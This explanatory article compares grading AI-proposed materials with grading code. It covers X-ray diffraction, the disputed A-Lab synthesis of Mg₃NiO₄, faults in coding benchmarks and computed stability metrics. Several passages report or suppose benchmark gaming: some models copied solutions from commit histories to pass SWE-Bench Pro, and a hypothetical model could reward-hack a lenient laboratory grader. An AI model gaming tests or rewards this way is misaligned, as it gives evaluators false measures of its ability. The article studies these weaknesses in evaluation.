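# Evaluating AI in materials science: why checking a proposed material is harder than checking code

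## Background: from a proposed material to a measured sample

Materials science is the study of how a material's composition and structure determine its properties. Materials scientists also search for new materials, such as better battery electrodes, catalysts and magnets, and AI systems now help. Some propose compounds that nobody has reported. Others suggest recipes for making them, direct laboratory robots or interpret the measurements. AI has produced many proposals. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the 2.2 million stable crystals that Google DeepMind reported predicting in its GNoME database with the roughly 200,000 entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main catalogue of known crystals.

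Evaluating an AI system that proposes materials requires checking its proposals, which is difficult because someone has to make a sample, measure it and interpret the measurement. The vocabulary for this kind of evaluation comes from computing, where answers are much easier to check.

### Grading an answer

An evaluation, or eval, is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring an AI system's answers. A benchmark is a fixed evaluation that many groups share. The grader is the procedure, program or person that determines whether an answer passes.

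Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The grader is a unit test, a short program that runs the function on a chosen input and compares the output with a stored answer, such as 2 for the list 3, 1, 2. The stored answer is the label, meaning what somebody recorded as correct. Ground truth is what is actually correct, here the median as mathematicians define it. The two usually agree, but a label can be wrong. The median of 1, 2, 3, 4 is 2.5, halfway between the two middle numbers, so if whoever wrote the test typed 3 by mistake, the label would not match the ground truth.

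A grader can accept a wrong answer, which is a false pass, or reject a right one, which is a false fail. A median function that sorts the list and returns one middle item is wrong for a list like 1, 2, 3, 4, but it will pass a test that contains only lists of odd length. A correct function returns 2.5 for that list, but it will fail when the grader compares its answer with the mistyped label.

### Crystals, phases and disorder

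The ground truth for a material is a fact about its atoms. In a crystal, the atoms sit in a repeating arrangement. Crystallographers describe it with a unit cell (a small box that fills the whole crystal when copied in three directions) and a list of the atoms' positions inside the cell. The cell and the positions together are the crystal structure. Table salt, NaCl, has a cubic cell with an edge of 5.64 ångströms (Å), where one ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. Potassium chloride, KCl, has the same arrangement in a larger cell, with an edge of 6.29 Å, because potassium ions are bigger than sodium ions.

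A phase is one distinct crystalline material within a sample, and a sample with several phases is multiphase. A mixture of NaCl and KCl powders, for example, has two phases, however finely it is mixed. A chemical formula is not enough to identify a phase, because the same elements in the same proportions can crystallise in different structures, called polymorphs. Diamond and graphite, for example, are both pure carbon.

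Formulas can also vary continuously. A water molecule always has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen, but many inorganic solids have no such fixed ratio. If a chemist melts NaCl and KCl together and cools the melt quickly, the result is a solid solution, Na₁₋ₓKₓCl, in which x can take any value from 0 to 1. The chlorine atoms keep their usual sites, and sodium and potassium are scattered at random over the remaining sites. This random sharing of one kind of site is called compositional disorder. *Solid–solid phase equilibria in the NaCl–KCl system* (Anwar, Leitold and Peters, 2020) describes such solids as "structurally ordered but compositionally disordered", meaning that the sites form a perfect lattice but the occupants follow no pattern. When x is 0.5, a crystallographer writes that each metal site holds half a sodium and half a potassium.

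An ordered structure with the same overall formula would have separate sites for each element. It would be a different crystal structure from the disordered one, often with a larger cell or lower symmetry. This difference causes much of the difficulty in judging proposed materials.

### What a peak position reveals

Researchers usually identify the phases in a powder by powder X-ray diffraction (XRD). An instrument sends X-rays of one wavelength into the powder and records how strongly they scatter at each angle. The result is a pattern of peaks that, according to *Verifiable pXRD* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), encodes the sample's phase composition and the symmetry, lattice dimensions and atomic arrangement of its crystals.

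The peaks come from layers of atoms. Picture two parallel layers a distance d apart, with X-rays striking both at a glancing angle θ. The wave that reflects from the lower layer travels further than the wave from the upper one, by d sin θ on the way in and d sin θ on the way out. Where that extra distance is a whole number n of wavelengths λ, the two waves leave in step and reinforce each other. This condition is Bragg's law:

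nλ = 2d sin θ

At other angles, the waves from thousands of layers cancel. A powder suits the method because its tiny crystals point in every direction, so for any set of layers some crystals lie at the right angle to the beam. Instruments report 2θ, the angle between the incoming and outgoing beams.

Crystallographers label each set of layers with three whole numbers. In a cubic crystal the (200) layers lie half a cell edge apart, and in NaCl they give the strongest peak. With n = 1 and d equal to half the cell edge a, Bragg's law shrinks to sin θ = λ/a. Laboratory instruments commonly use X-rays from copper, with a wavelength of 1.5406 Å, so for NaCl sin θ = 1.5406/5.64 = 0.273, θ is 15.85° and the peak appears at 31.7°. The same sum works for the other crystals:

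| Crystal | Cell edge (Å) | Spacing of (200) layers (Å) | Peak position, 2θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaCl | 5.64 | 2.82 | 31.7° |
| Half-and-half solid solution | 5.965 | 2.98 | 29.9° |
| KCl | 6.29 | 3.145 | 28.4° |

The middle row relies on Vegard's law, the rule of thumb that the cell edge of a solid solution lies on a straight line between those of its two ingredients. The law is a good approximation here, but Walker, Verma and colleagues (2004), in *Halite-sylvite thermoelasticity*, measured cell volumes slightly larger than ideal, so the real peak is at a slightly lower angle. The peak moves by about a third of a degree for every tenth of the sodium that potassium replaces, so a chemist who knows that the sample is a sodium–potassium chloride can work out its composition from one peak.

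Brady (1997), in *Making Solid Solutions with Alkali Halides (and Breaking Them)*, turns this into a classroom exercise, and the results are a good warning for anyone designing a grader. Students start from equal amounts of the two salts. When they dissolve the mix in water and let it evaporate, the powder gives two peaks, one for each salt. When they melt the mix at 800 °C and cool it quickly, they get one peak in between, from a nearly uniform solid solution. If they then hold that solid at 450 °C for 24 hours, it separates into a sodium-rich and a potassium-rich phase and there are two peaks again. A short grinding in a mortar also brings back the peaks of the separate salts. (Brady labels the peak (111), but the strong one in this range is the (200): RRUFF's *Halite R070534*, a reference pattern for natural NaCl, has the (111) at 27.38° with less than a tenth of the intensity.)

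All of these samples contain the same elements in the same proportions, so an analysis of the elements alone could not tell them apart. Diffraction readily distinguishes the solid solution from the mixtures. The grinding result is more troubling because grinding is a routine step in preparing a powder for measurement, and in this case it changes the sample. Brady reports being puzzled by early results until the effects of grinding and damp became clear.

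A peak's position gives only a distance between layers, so any other crystal with layers 2.98 Å apart would also produce a peak at 29.9°. The other peaks and their relative heights rule out many other candidates. But as Chen and colleagues note, even when a structure's calculated pattern closely fits the whole measurement, some other structure might fit as well or better.

### One compound from proposal to verdict

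Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel, has gone through every stage from computed structure to disputed result. It began as an entry in the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials. In the computed structure, magnesium and nickel occupy separate sites. Every entry in the database is ordered in this way because the underlying quantum-mechanical calculations cannot handle a fraction of an atom.

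The compound then became a target for the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley introduced in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). The team picked 57 targets that had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, were calculated to be at or very near the limit of stability, and should survive in air. For each target, machine-learning models trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes, each with a set of starting powders, called precursors, and a temperature.

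At the A-Lab, robots weighed out the precursors, mixed them with ethanol and ceramic balls for nine minutes, dried the slurry and heated it in a furnace for four hours. Reactions between solids are slow because atoms have to move from grain to grain, and they often stop before they finish. The crucible may then hold a mixture of the target, unreacted precursors and intermediate compounds. Many of the A-Lab's successful samples had prominent by-products, and only 30% of the 353 recipes it tried produced their target at all.

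After the product cooled, a robot ground it and an instrument took an eight-minute diffraction scan. A neural network predicted which phases were present. A second program checked the prediction and estimated how much of each phase the sample contained, using Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals to fit the whole diffraction pattern. The laboratory stopped testing new recipes once the target made up more than half of the product.

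Mg₃NiO₄ did not reach that point without intervention. The team attributed the failure to slow reactions, reground the powder by hand, heated it to a higher temperature and then counted the compound as made. Leeman and colleagues examined the published diffraction pattern and disagreed. The predicted structure should give a peak near 21.1°, the angle Bragg's law gives for layers one cell edge (about 4.20 Å) apart, but the measured pattern had no such peak. The peak appears only if magnesium and nickel are ordered. If they share their sites at random, the layers halfway between have the same average mix of atoms, and the waves scattered from those layers cancel the peak.

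The length of the cell edge was a second clue. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the rock-salt structure of NaCl, with edges of 4.214 Å and 4.172 Å, and they mix in all proportions. The sample's edge was 4.203 Å, about a quarter of the way from the magnesium end to the nickel end, as Vegard's law predicts for a solid solution with three magnesium atoms to each nickel. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made a member of a solid-solution series that chemists have studied for years. They added that a different synthesis might still produce the ordered compound.

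The dispute is about what can be claimed from the sample, as there is little disagreement about how its atoms are arranged. Szymanski and colleagues had themselves fitted the pattern with a disordered structure, and their criterion for success allowed disordered versions of a target.

### Five claims in one sentence

"The AI found a material" can mean any of five things, and each needs its own evidence.

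| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The synthesis produced something | Peaks that the starting powders cannot account for |
| The product has the predicted structure | Features of the pattern that the predicted arrangement gives and its close alternatives do not |
| It is new | A comparison with every known material that could plausibly have formed, disordered ones included |
| It is stable | A lower energy than any competing phase or mixture of phases, or a sample that does not decompose when held under the stated conditions |
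| It has the useful property | A measurement of that property on a sample pure enough for the result to belong to the material |

For Mg₃NiO₄, the evidence above supports the claim that a reaction took place but not the claim about structure. That case was easy because one missing peak was decisive. X-rays scatter from electrons, so elements with nearly equal numbers of electrons are hard to distinguish by X-ray diffraction. Leeman and colleagues give the example of another A-Lab target, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, in which tin and antimony differ by one electron per atom. The calculated patterns of the predicted ordered compound and a known disordered one are almost identical, so a good fit to the first is not evidence against the second, and another technique is needed to distinguish them. Measuring elemental composition does not help when both candidates contain the same elements. In a multiphase sample,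 it also gives an average over all the phases, which may not match any of them.

Whether a material is new depends partly on the definition. Researchers in different fields may disagree about whether a solid solution with x = 0.1 is a different material from one with x = 0.2, so Leeman and colleagues ask anyone claiming a new material to explain how it differs from the known ones. The word "new" can also mean less than readers assume. In *Author Correction*, a January 2026 correction to the A-Lab paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that they had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science.

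A material's stability does not determine whether it can be made. Anwar and colleagues report that solid NaCl and KCl mix in every proportion only between 505 °C and 657 °C, and that below this range a range of intermediate compositions separates into two phases. The half-and-half crystal is therefore unstable at room temperature, yet Brady's students can make it in minutes and measure it. Conversely, a stable compound may not form in the time a furnace run allows. Calculations had classed 16 of the 17 targets that the A-Lab failed to obtain as stable, and the team blamed slow reactions for 11 of the 17 failures.

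The search is usually for a material with a useful property, but the claim that a material has that property comes last because it depends on the other claims. If a powder is half target material and half by-product, either could be responsible for a good conductivity reading. The A-Lab's 17-day run did not reach this stage, and Szymanski and colleagues list device performance as something future versions of the laboratory might investigate.

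## What a code grader has that a laboratory grader lacks

Two teams of specialists gave opposite grades to the same diffraction pattern of Mg₃NiO₄. A unit test seldom allows that kind of disagreement, because it either passes or fails. Grading code is also faster and cheaper than grading laboratory work, but its other advantages would remain however fast and cheap laboratories became.

### Cost, delay and starting again

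FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, illustrates how a code grader works. Its 150 tasks come from open-source software projects (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). An AI system receives a short request and a copy of the project's source files, called a repository, and returns a change to the code. Software adds test files to the repository, runs them and cleans up. Other checks run a command and look for exit code 0, the number a program returns when it finishes without an error.

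Such checks need little more than computer time, so evaluators can repeat them freely. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a study of an older coding benchmark, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on each problem. That came to 8,832 graded attempts for the 138 problems it went on to audit. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day, and would need 14 months to make that many attempts at the same pace. Each A-Lab result took at least four and a quarter hours, counting only the mixing, the time in the furnace and the X-ray scan.

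Most of the effort in a code grader goes into writing it. Each FrontierCode task took more than 40 hours of work by a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The whole set took over 6,000 hours, but nobody has to repeat that work when the next model comes out. A laboratory also takes work to set up, and it then needs fresh powder, furnace time and instrument time for every sample.

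Laboratory delays already affect how companies publish benchmarks for materials. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* ranks language models on their search for electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which chipmakers want for stacking memory on top of processors. The leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found an average of 4.0 materials per run that passed the computed checks. It also found one candidate with a plausible synthesis route, while the other six models found none. The company published this ranking without waiting for laboratory results, and it is still trying to make the candidates.

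A code grader can also start from exactly the same program every time. In Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each task begins with a checked-out copy of the repository, which the AI works on inside a container (an isolated software environment). One of FrontierCode's checks returns to the original, faulty code and runs the AI's new tests on it. The tests have to fail there, since a test that passes on the faulty code has not detected the fault. A chemist cannot turn a heated powder back into its precursors, so another attempt needs another sample. Brady's salt experiments showed how much a little grinding or damp can alter a sample.

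Code tests are not always repeatable either. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail for no good reason, depending on the operating system or Python version. Engineers can deal with this by running the tests in identical copies of one environment. The problem is harder in materials research, according to Liam Fedus, a co-founder of the AI materials company Periodic Labs. In a podcast interview covered in 机器之心's Chinese-language article *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), he said that two groups can run the same experiment and reach different conclusions. He also said that papers often omit key details, and that the statement "we synthesised this material" can leave a million degrees of freedom unspecified.

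### Faults in coding benchmarks

The specification for a code task is written down in tests that an auditor can read and run, though it may still be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The AI sees a user's description of a problem and the code before it was repaired, and hidden tests check its fix. Three experts reviewed each problem before release.

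In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. At least six engineers had independently reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many working solutions. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description never mentioned. One such problem came from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

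OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 faulty problems, which is about 16% of the 500 if all the others were sound. This selection also made the audit a poor way to find false passes, which would mostly be among the problems that models solved.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks needed an `edit_only` parameter that the problem statement did not explicitly require, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned of the parameter from a later release of the software.

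OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Human reviewers put the figure at 34.1%, and a review by AI agents under human supervision put it at 27.4%. A separate audit, reported in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This time OpenAI did find false passes. The reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The best pass rate had by then reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

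Code can pass a sound set of tests and still fall short of what users want. Lu and colleagues cite experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote changes that maintainers would not accept. FrontierCode therefore grades whether a maintainer would accept the change into the project. In one task, the AI has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The program prints the same text either way, but the change fails because a later edit to the function could send the two parts of the message to different places.

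Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) takes this further. In the experience of Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, models have trouble inferring what a user wants and respecting unstated constraints. Most benchmarks do not reveal this because they provide a complete specification. A FrontierCode 2.0 prompt might mention a bug in one part of the code when a similar part nearby has the same bug, and a thorough programmer would fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version.

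Grading code quality relies on judgement. A language model reads the change and scores it against a criterion that the maintainer wrote. Cognition tests these criteria by having each task's author try to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution, then write a valid but unusual solution to see whether the grader rejects it. The author can do both at a keyboard, but testing a laboratory grader in the same way would require physically making the misleading samples.

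### Which difficulties are peculiar to physical work

Reading the result of a code test takes no expertise. An X-ray diffractometer produces a list of intensities, and someone still has to work out which crystalline phases produced them. Each simulated pattern that Chen and colleagues use contains 8,501 intensities. Yadav, Cheng and Doucet (2026), in *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning*, call automated phase identification a major bottleneck for autonomous discovery. One reason, according to *Dara* (2025), which introduces a program for the task, is that several reference phases can often fit the same pattern.

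| Difficulty | Peculiar to physical work? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per check | No, but larger | Running tests costs money too, but a laboratory also uses up material |
| Delay | No, but larger | Large sets of tests also take time to run |
| Poor repeatability | No, but larger | Engineers can copy a software environment exactly, whereas a furnace run has many conditions that nobody records |
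| Incomplete specification | No | Experts disagree about what makes a good change to a program, as they do about what makes a new material |
| No return to the start | Yes | A copied file is identical to the original, but a second sample is a different object |
| No stated verdict | Partly | Code review needs judgement too, but the reviewer can read the whole program; nobody can read off the positions of the atoms in a sample |

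The last two rows matter most when someone finds a mistake in the grader. If a test is wrong, its author can correct it and regrade every answer, because the answers are stored in full. Laboratories can do part of this, as Leeman and colleagues did when they reinterpreted the A-Lab's published patterns without making any samples. But a new analysis cannot recover information that the original scan did not capture. Settling the case of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, for example, would require a different instrument and either the original sample or a new one.

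### Two kinds of verification

Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe finding a structure from a powder pattern as a verifiable task, and they distinguish two ways of verifying it.

Inference-time verification takes place while the system is working and needs no answer key. The system proposes a structure, calculates the pattern that the structure would give and compares it with the measured one. The method assumes that the measurement arose in this way:

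yᵢ = F(s\*, η\*; λ)(2θᵢ) + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is the intensity at the angle 2θᵢ, s\* is the true structure and λ is the X-ray wavelength. The symbol η\* stands for everything else in the calculation F that affects the pattern, such as the instrument's contribution to peak width. The final term, εᵢ, covers noise and any physics that the calculation omits. The system is given the intensities and the wavelength, and has to choose the structure and the other settings together. The usual measure of misfit is the weighted-profile residual, or Rwp, a percentage that is lower when the calculated pattern is closer to the measured one. A wrong structure can still have a low Rwp if adjustments to the other settings compensate for the error.

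Verification during evaluation compares the proposed structure with a known one that the system cannot see. Chen and colleagues use a program called StructureMatcher, which tries to line up the two crystals and accepts the answer if the cell lengths agree within 20%, the angles agree within 5° and each atom is close enough to its counterpart. This is possible on their benchmark, pXRD-Bench, because they calculated all 200 diffraction patterns from known structures. Their best agent recovered 69% of the structures. They also tested a version of their method on 15 patterns from real powders, where the main result they report is the average quality of the fit.

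Coding has both kinds of verification too. An AI system can write and run its own tests as it works, and hidden tests can grade the final result. People can write the hidden tests before any AI has solved the task because they know what the program should do. Nobody knows the structure of a real, newly made powder in advance, so only inference-time verification is available, and a low residual cannot rule out other structures.

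### The case for nature as the grader

Fedus and his Periodic Labs co-founder, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, are much more optimistic about using experiments as graders. Fedus co-created ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Cubuk led materials and chemistry research at Google DeepMind. Their company uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score called a reward and learns to produce answers that score higher. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, Fedus says the goal is to replace rewards from math and code graders with a physical one: "Nature is our RL environment".

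The first version of ChatGPT learned from people's preferences between answers, and that reward did not measure whether a calculation was right. Models improved greatly at mathematics and code once the rewards measured correctness. Fedus argues that existing data cannot provide a similar measure of correctness for physics and chemistry. When an engineer at the company looked up one physical property, the published values spanned many orders of magnitude, and a model trained on them could at best reproduce that spread. Researchers also rarely publish failed experiments, so the literature contains little information about what does not work. Simulations can fill some of the gaps, but they have their own errors, which only experiments can correct.

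Cubuk adds that the signal from an experiment is "hard to hack". If the goal is a tougher or more ductile material, the laboratory measures that property and the model learns from the measurement. Coding benchmarks can be easier to hack. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. A model cannot copy or memorise measurements of a compound that nobody has made, because none exist.

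Fedus took the same position in the interview that 机器之心 covered in October 2026, saying that an AI system that had read everything humans have written and run simulations would still have only hypotheses until it tested them. The company regards laboratory experiments as non-negotiable.

The founders have a commercial interest in this view, as they had just raised $300 million to build such laboratories when they gave the earlier interview. The interviewer, Anjney Midha, was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the investment. In *Investing in Periodic Labs*, Midha (2025) makes an even stronger claim than the founders, writing that when you predict a material's properties and then synthesise it, "you know definitively whether you were right".

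### What the system actually receives

The founders are right that nature fixes how the atoms in the sample are arranged, regardless of what the model predicted or what the grader concludes. But the model's reward is based on that arrangement only indirectly. Someone prepares part of the product and measures how it scatters X-rays, a program infers which phases are present, and a rule converts the phases into a score. People choose the program and the rule, and either can be wrong even though nature determines how the powder scatters X-rays.

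A model trained with the A-Lab's rule, which accepted disordered versions of a target, would have earned a reward for the Mg₃NiO₄ powder, but it would have earned nothing under a rule based on Leeman and colleagues' reading. With the A-Lab's rule, a model could raise its score by favouring targets with easily made disordered versions, or targets containing elements that are hard to tell apart with X-rays. This would be reward hacking even if every measurement were accurate.

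The objection is weaker for the properties that Cubuk mentions. Measuring toughness takes fewer inferences than identifying a structure. So does measuring the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting, which is Cubuk's first suggestion for tracking the company's progress. A manufacturer that needs a tough part may not care which phases it contains, as long as the next batch is equally tough. But the objection applies again when someone credits the property to a particular compound.

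Fedus said in the October interview that soon after Periodic Labs set up a small laboratory, its scientists and engineers were asking for help because they could not make sense of so much data. The company's first model, Periodic Neon, came out in September 2026. It has about a trillion parameters and was built to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns. It outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic Labs built. A model like this could make a laboratory grader much faster and perhaps more accurate. But if its readings provide the reward for another model, its errors will affect what that model learns too.

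Fedus says the company also compares its experiments with simulations and published work, which should catch some of these mistakes. Repeating the measurement reduces random noise but would catch fewer of them. Every further scan of the Mg₃NiO₄ sample would also lack the peak at 21.1°, so a grader that accepted the first scan would accept the rest.

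## Screening by computation and what a computed score can stand for

A laboratory can test only a small share of the materials that AI systems propose, so researchers usually screen them by computation first. The most common screen checks stability by comparing the energy of the proposed crystal with those of other phases that the same atoms could form. These energies usually come from density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical approximation for computing a material's energy and properties.

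### Energy above the hull

A crystal is unstable if its atoms could reach a lower energy by rearranging into other phases. The energy above the hull measures how much lower, as the crystal's computed energy minus that of the lowest-energy mixture of competing phases with the same overall composition. It is measured in electronvolts (eV) or thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom.

Take two invented elements, A and B, with two known compounds. The formation energy is a phase's energy relative to the separate elements.

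| Phase | Share of B atoms | Formation energy (eV/atom) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| A₃B | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| AB | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| B | 1 | 0 |

If you plot formation energy per atom against composition and stretch a string tightly under the points, the string is the convex hull. It touches A, AB and B. At one-quarter B, the hull is at −0.20 eV per atom and A₃B is at −0.17, so A₃B is 0.03 eV (30 meV) per atom above the hull. Counting atoms gives the same answer. One unit of A₃B has four atoms and a formation energy of −0.68 eV. If it splits into one unit of AB and two atoms of A, the total is −0.80 eV, so the split releases 0.12 eV, or 0.03 eV per atom. A₃B is therefore unstable, even though it has a lower energy than the separate elements.

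Now suppose someone computes the energy of a new compound, A₂B, and gets −0.30 eV per atom. The old hull was at −0.267 eV per atom for that composition, so A₂B is stable and the hull moves down to include it. A₃B is now 55 meV per atom above the hull, although nothing about A₃B has changed. The score depends on which competing compounds are in the database, and a missing competitor makes a candidate look more stable than it is.

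Many real materials are slightly unstable by this measure. Diamond, for example, is less stable than graphite. A survey of the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database found that about half of the reported materials are on the hull and 90% of the rest are within 67 meV per atom of it (cited in Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026, *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*). Some researchers therefore accept materials up to 100 meV per atom above the hull, while others accept only those on it.

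### A learned model in place of DFT

DFT calculations take up to 45% of the computing time on Archer2, a British national supercomputer, according to *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025). To save time, researchers train neural networks on DFT results. The most successful kind, the universal interatomic potential, takes the elements and positions of the atoms and predicts the total energy and the force on each atom. In a process called relaxation, a program moves the atoms slightly in the direction of the forces, uses the network to recalculate the forces, and repeats this until the forces almost vanish. Researchers then compare the final energy with the hull. Schlesinger and colleagues estimate that evaluating one material takes days by experiment, hours with DFT and minutes with a learned model.

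The network's errors matter most near the pass mark. Suppose a model puts every A–B compound 40 meV per atom too low. It gives A₃B an energy of −0.21 eV per atom, which is below the DFT hull at −0.20, so an unstable compound passes. If the hull also came from the model, AB would be at −0.44 and the hull at −0.22, and A₃B would correctly fail because half of the error cancels. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* explains that the benchmark always uses the DFT hull, which suits its purpose of testing models as a filter before DFT.

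A bias of this size is realistic. Schlesinger and colleagues compared CHGNet, a widely used potential, with DFT on 100 generated crystals and found that CHGNet's energies were too low by 25–35 meV per atom on average.

Random errors also produce false passes, because candidates just above the hull usually outnumber those below it. If 100 candidates are slightly below the hull and 500 slightly above, and the model puts one in ten of each group on the wrong side, it passes 90 stable candidates and 50 unstable ones, so more than a third of the passes are false.

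A model with a smaller average error is not always better at identifying stable crystals. Riebesell and colleagues compared a model called CGCNN with a variant, CGCNN+P, whose training data included slightly distorted crystals. The variant's average error was smaller, at 113 meV per atom against 138, but only 39% of the crystals it predicted to be stable were stable, against 44% for the original. More of the variant's predictions were close to the hull, where a small error can change whether a crystal is classified as stable.

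### Matbench Discovery

Matbench Discovery grades models on these verdicts. Its test crystals come from an earlier project that took structures from the Materials Project, replaced elements with chemically similar ones and relaxed the results with DFT. The project did this five times, each time adding the stable products to the pool of starting structures. For the preprint *Matbench Discovery*, Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2023) removed crystals with implausible energies, crystals that matched a Materials Project entry and duplicates, which reduced the 257,487 results to 215,488. Of these, 32,942 are on or below the hull of the Materials Project, and the benchmark labels them stable. A model receives each structure before relaxation, because relaxing it would require the DFT calculation that the model is supposed to save.

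Precision is the share of the crystals the model passes that are stable, and recall is the share of the stable crystals that it passes. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a high F1 requires both to be high. The discovery acceleration factor (DAF) is the precision divided by 15.3%, the share of crystals in the test set that are stable. It measures how many times more often the model's picks are stable than random picks would be, and it cannot exceed about 6.5.

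The Matbench Discovery leaderboard shows how far models have come:

| Model | Date added | Average error (meV/atom) | Precision | F1 | DAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | September 2022 | 75 | 0.441 | 0.569 | 2.88 |
| CHGNet | March 2023 | 63 | 0.514 | 0.613 | 3.36 |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | March 2025 | 18 | 0.928 | 0.925 | 6.07 |
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM | October 2026 | 17 | 0.942 | 0.933 | 6.16 |
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | October 2026 | 17 | 0.931 | 0.935 | 6.09 |

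The task is close to saturation, as F1 has risen by only 0.01 since March 2025. Much of the earlier improvement came with more training data. The best listed model trained only on the Materials Project's relaxation data has an F1 of 0.863, while the leaders were also trained on millions of other DFT-computed structures.

A precision of 93% depends on how many of the candidates are stable. The scores of DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT imply that it passes about 94% of the stable crystals and 1.3% of the unstable ones. In a pool of 100,000 candidates with only 1,000 stable ones, the same rates would give about 940 correct passes and 1,240 false ones, so the precision would drop to 43%. A similar drop is likely when a model is applied to more adventurous proposals, and its error rates may well be worse there too.

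Roughly 33,000 of the test crystals are labelled stable based on a fixed hull built from the Materials Project. Riebesell and colleagues found that only about 20,000 of them stay on the hull when it also includes the test crystals. They kept the fixed hull anyway, because if it were updated, each new crystal could turn an earlier success into a failure. They acknowledge that this choice can overstate performance.

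Relaxation can also stop on an energy ridge instead of at the bottom of a valley, because the forces on the atoms vanish in both places. A crystal on a ridge is dynamically unstable, meaning that a small push would send its atoms to lower energy. Calculating its vibrations would reveal this, but doing so with DFT took too much computing time for the test set. The leaderboard's combined score now gives 40% of its weight to a separate test of vibrations and heat conduction, 50% to F1 and 10% to the accuracy of the relaxed geometry.

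### Stable, unique and novel

Generative models propose crystals of their own, so there is no fixed set of labelled answers to compare them with. Researchers usually report the SUN rate, the fraction of the generated structures that are stable, unique and novel at once. Negishi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling*, set out the usual definitions. For the generated crystals x₁ to xₙ, they amount to:

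- S(xᵢ) = 1 if the energy above the hull is within the chosen threshold, and 0 otherwise
- U(xᵢ) = 1 if xᵢ matches none of the crystals generated before it, and 0 otherwise
- N(xᵢ) = 1 if xᵢ matches nothing in the training data, and 0 otherwise

The SUN rate is the average of S × U × N over all n crystals.

Two of the three terms in the SUN rate, unique and novel, depend on what counts as a match. The usual tool is StructureMatcher, which Chen and colleagues used to grade structures on pXRD-Bench. Before lining up two crystals, it checks that their compositions are the same and reduces both to their smallest repeating cells. Looser tolerances make more pairs match, so fewer crystals count as unique or novel and the SUN rate falls. On pXRD-Bench, looser tolerances make passing easier, because a structure passes if it matches the hidden one.

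A hard cut-off for matching can also make the uniqueness score depend on the order in which crystals are checked. Suppose crystal P matches Q and Q matches R, but P and R are too far apart to match. In the order P, Q, R, only P counts as unique, but in the order P, R, Q, both P and R do. Negishi and colleagues shuffled one set of 10,000 generated crystals five times and got uniqueness scores from 0.9940 to 0.9947, so the effect was tiny in that case. The cut-off on stability probably matters more. With a threshold of 100 meV per atom, a crystal at 101 meV per atom scores zero, the same as one at 1,000.

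The proposed alternative replaces the yes-or-no terms with graded ones. StructureMatcher labels two forms of zinc oxide "different", the same label it gives to zinc oxide and bismuth telluride. On the graded scale from 0 to 1, the two forms of zinc oxide are 0.114 apart, while zinc oxide and bismuth telluride are 0.881 apart.

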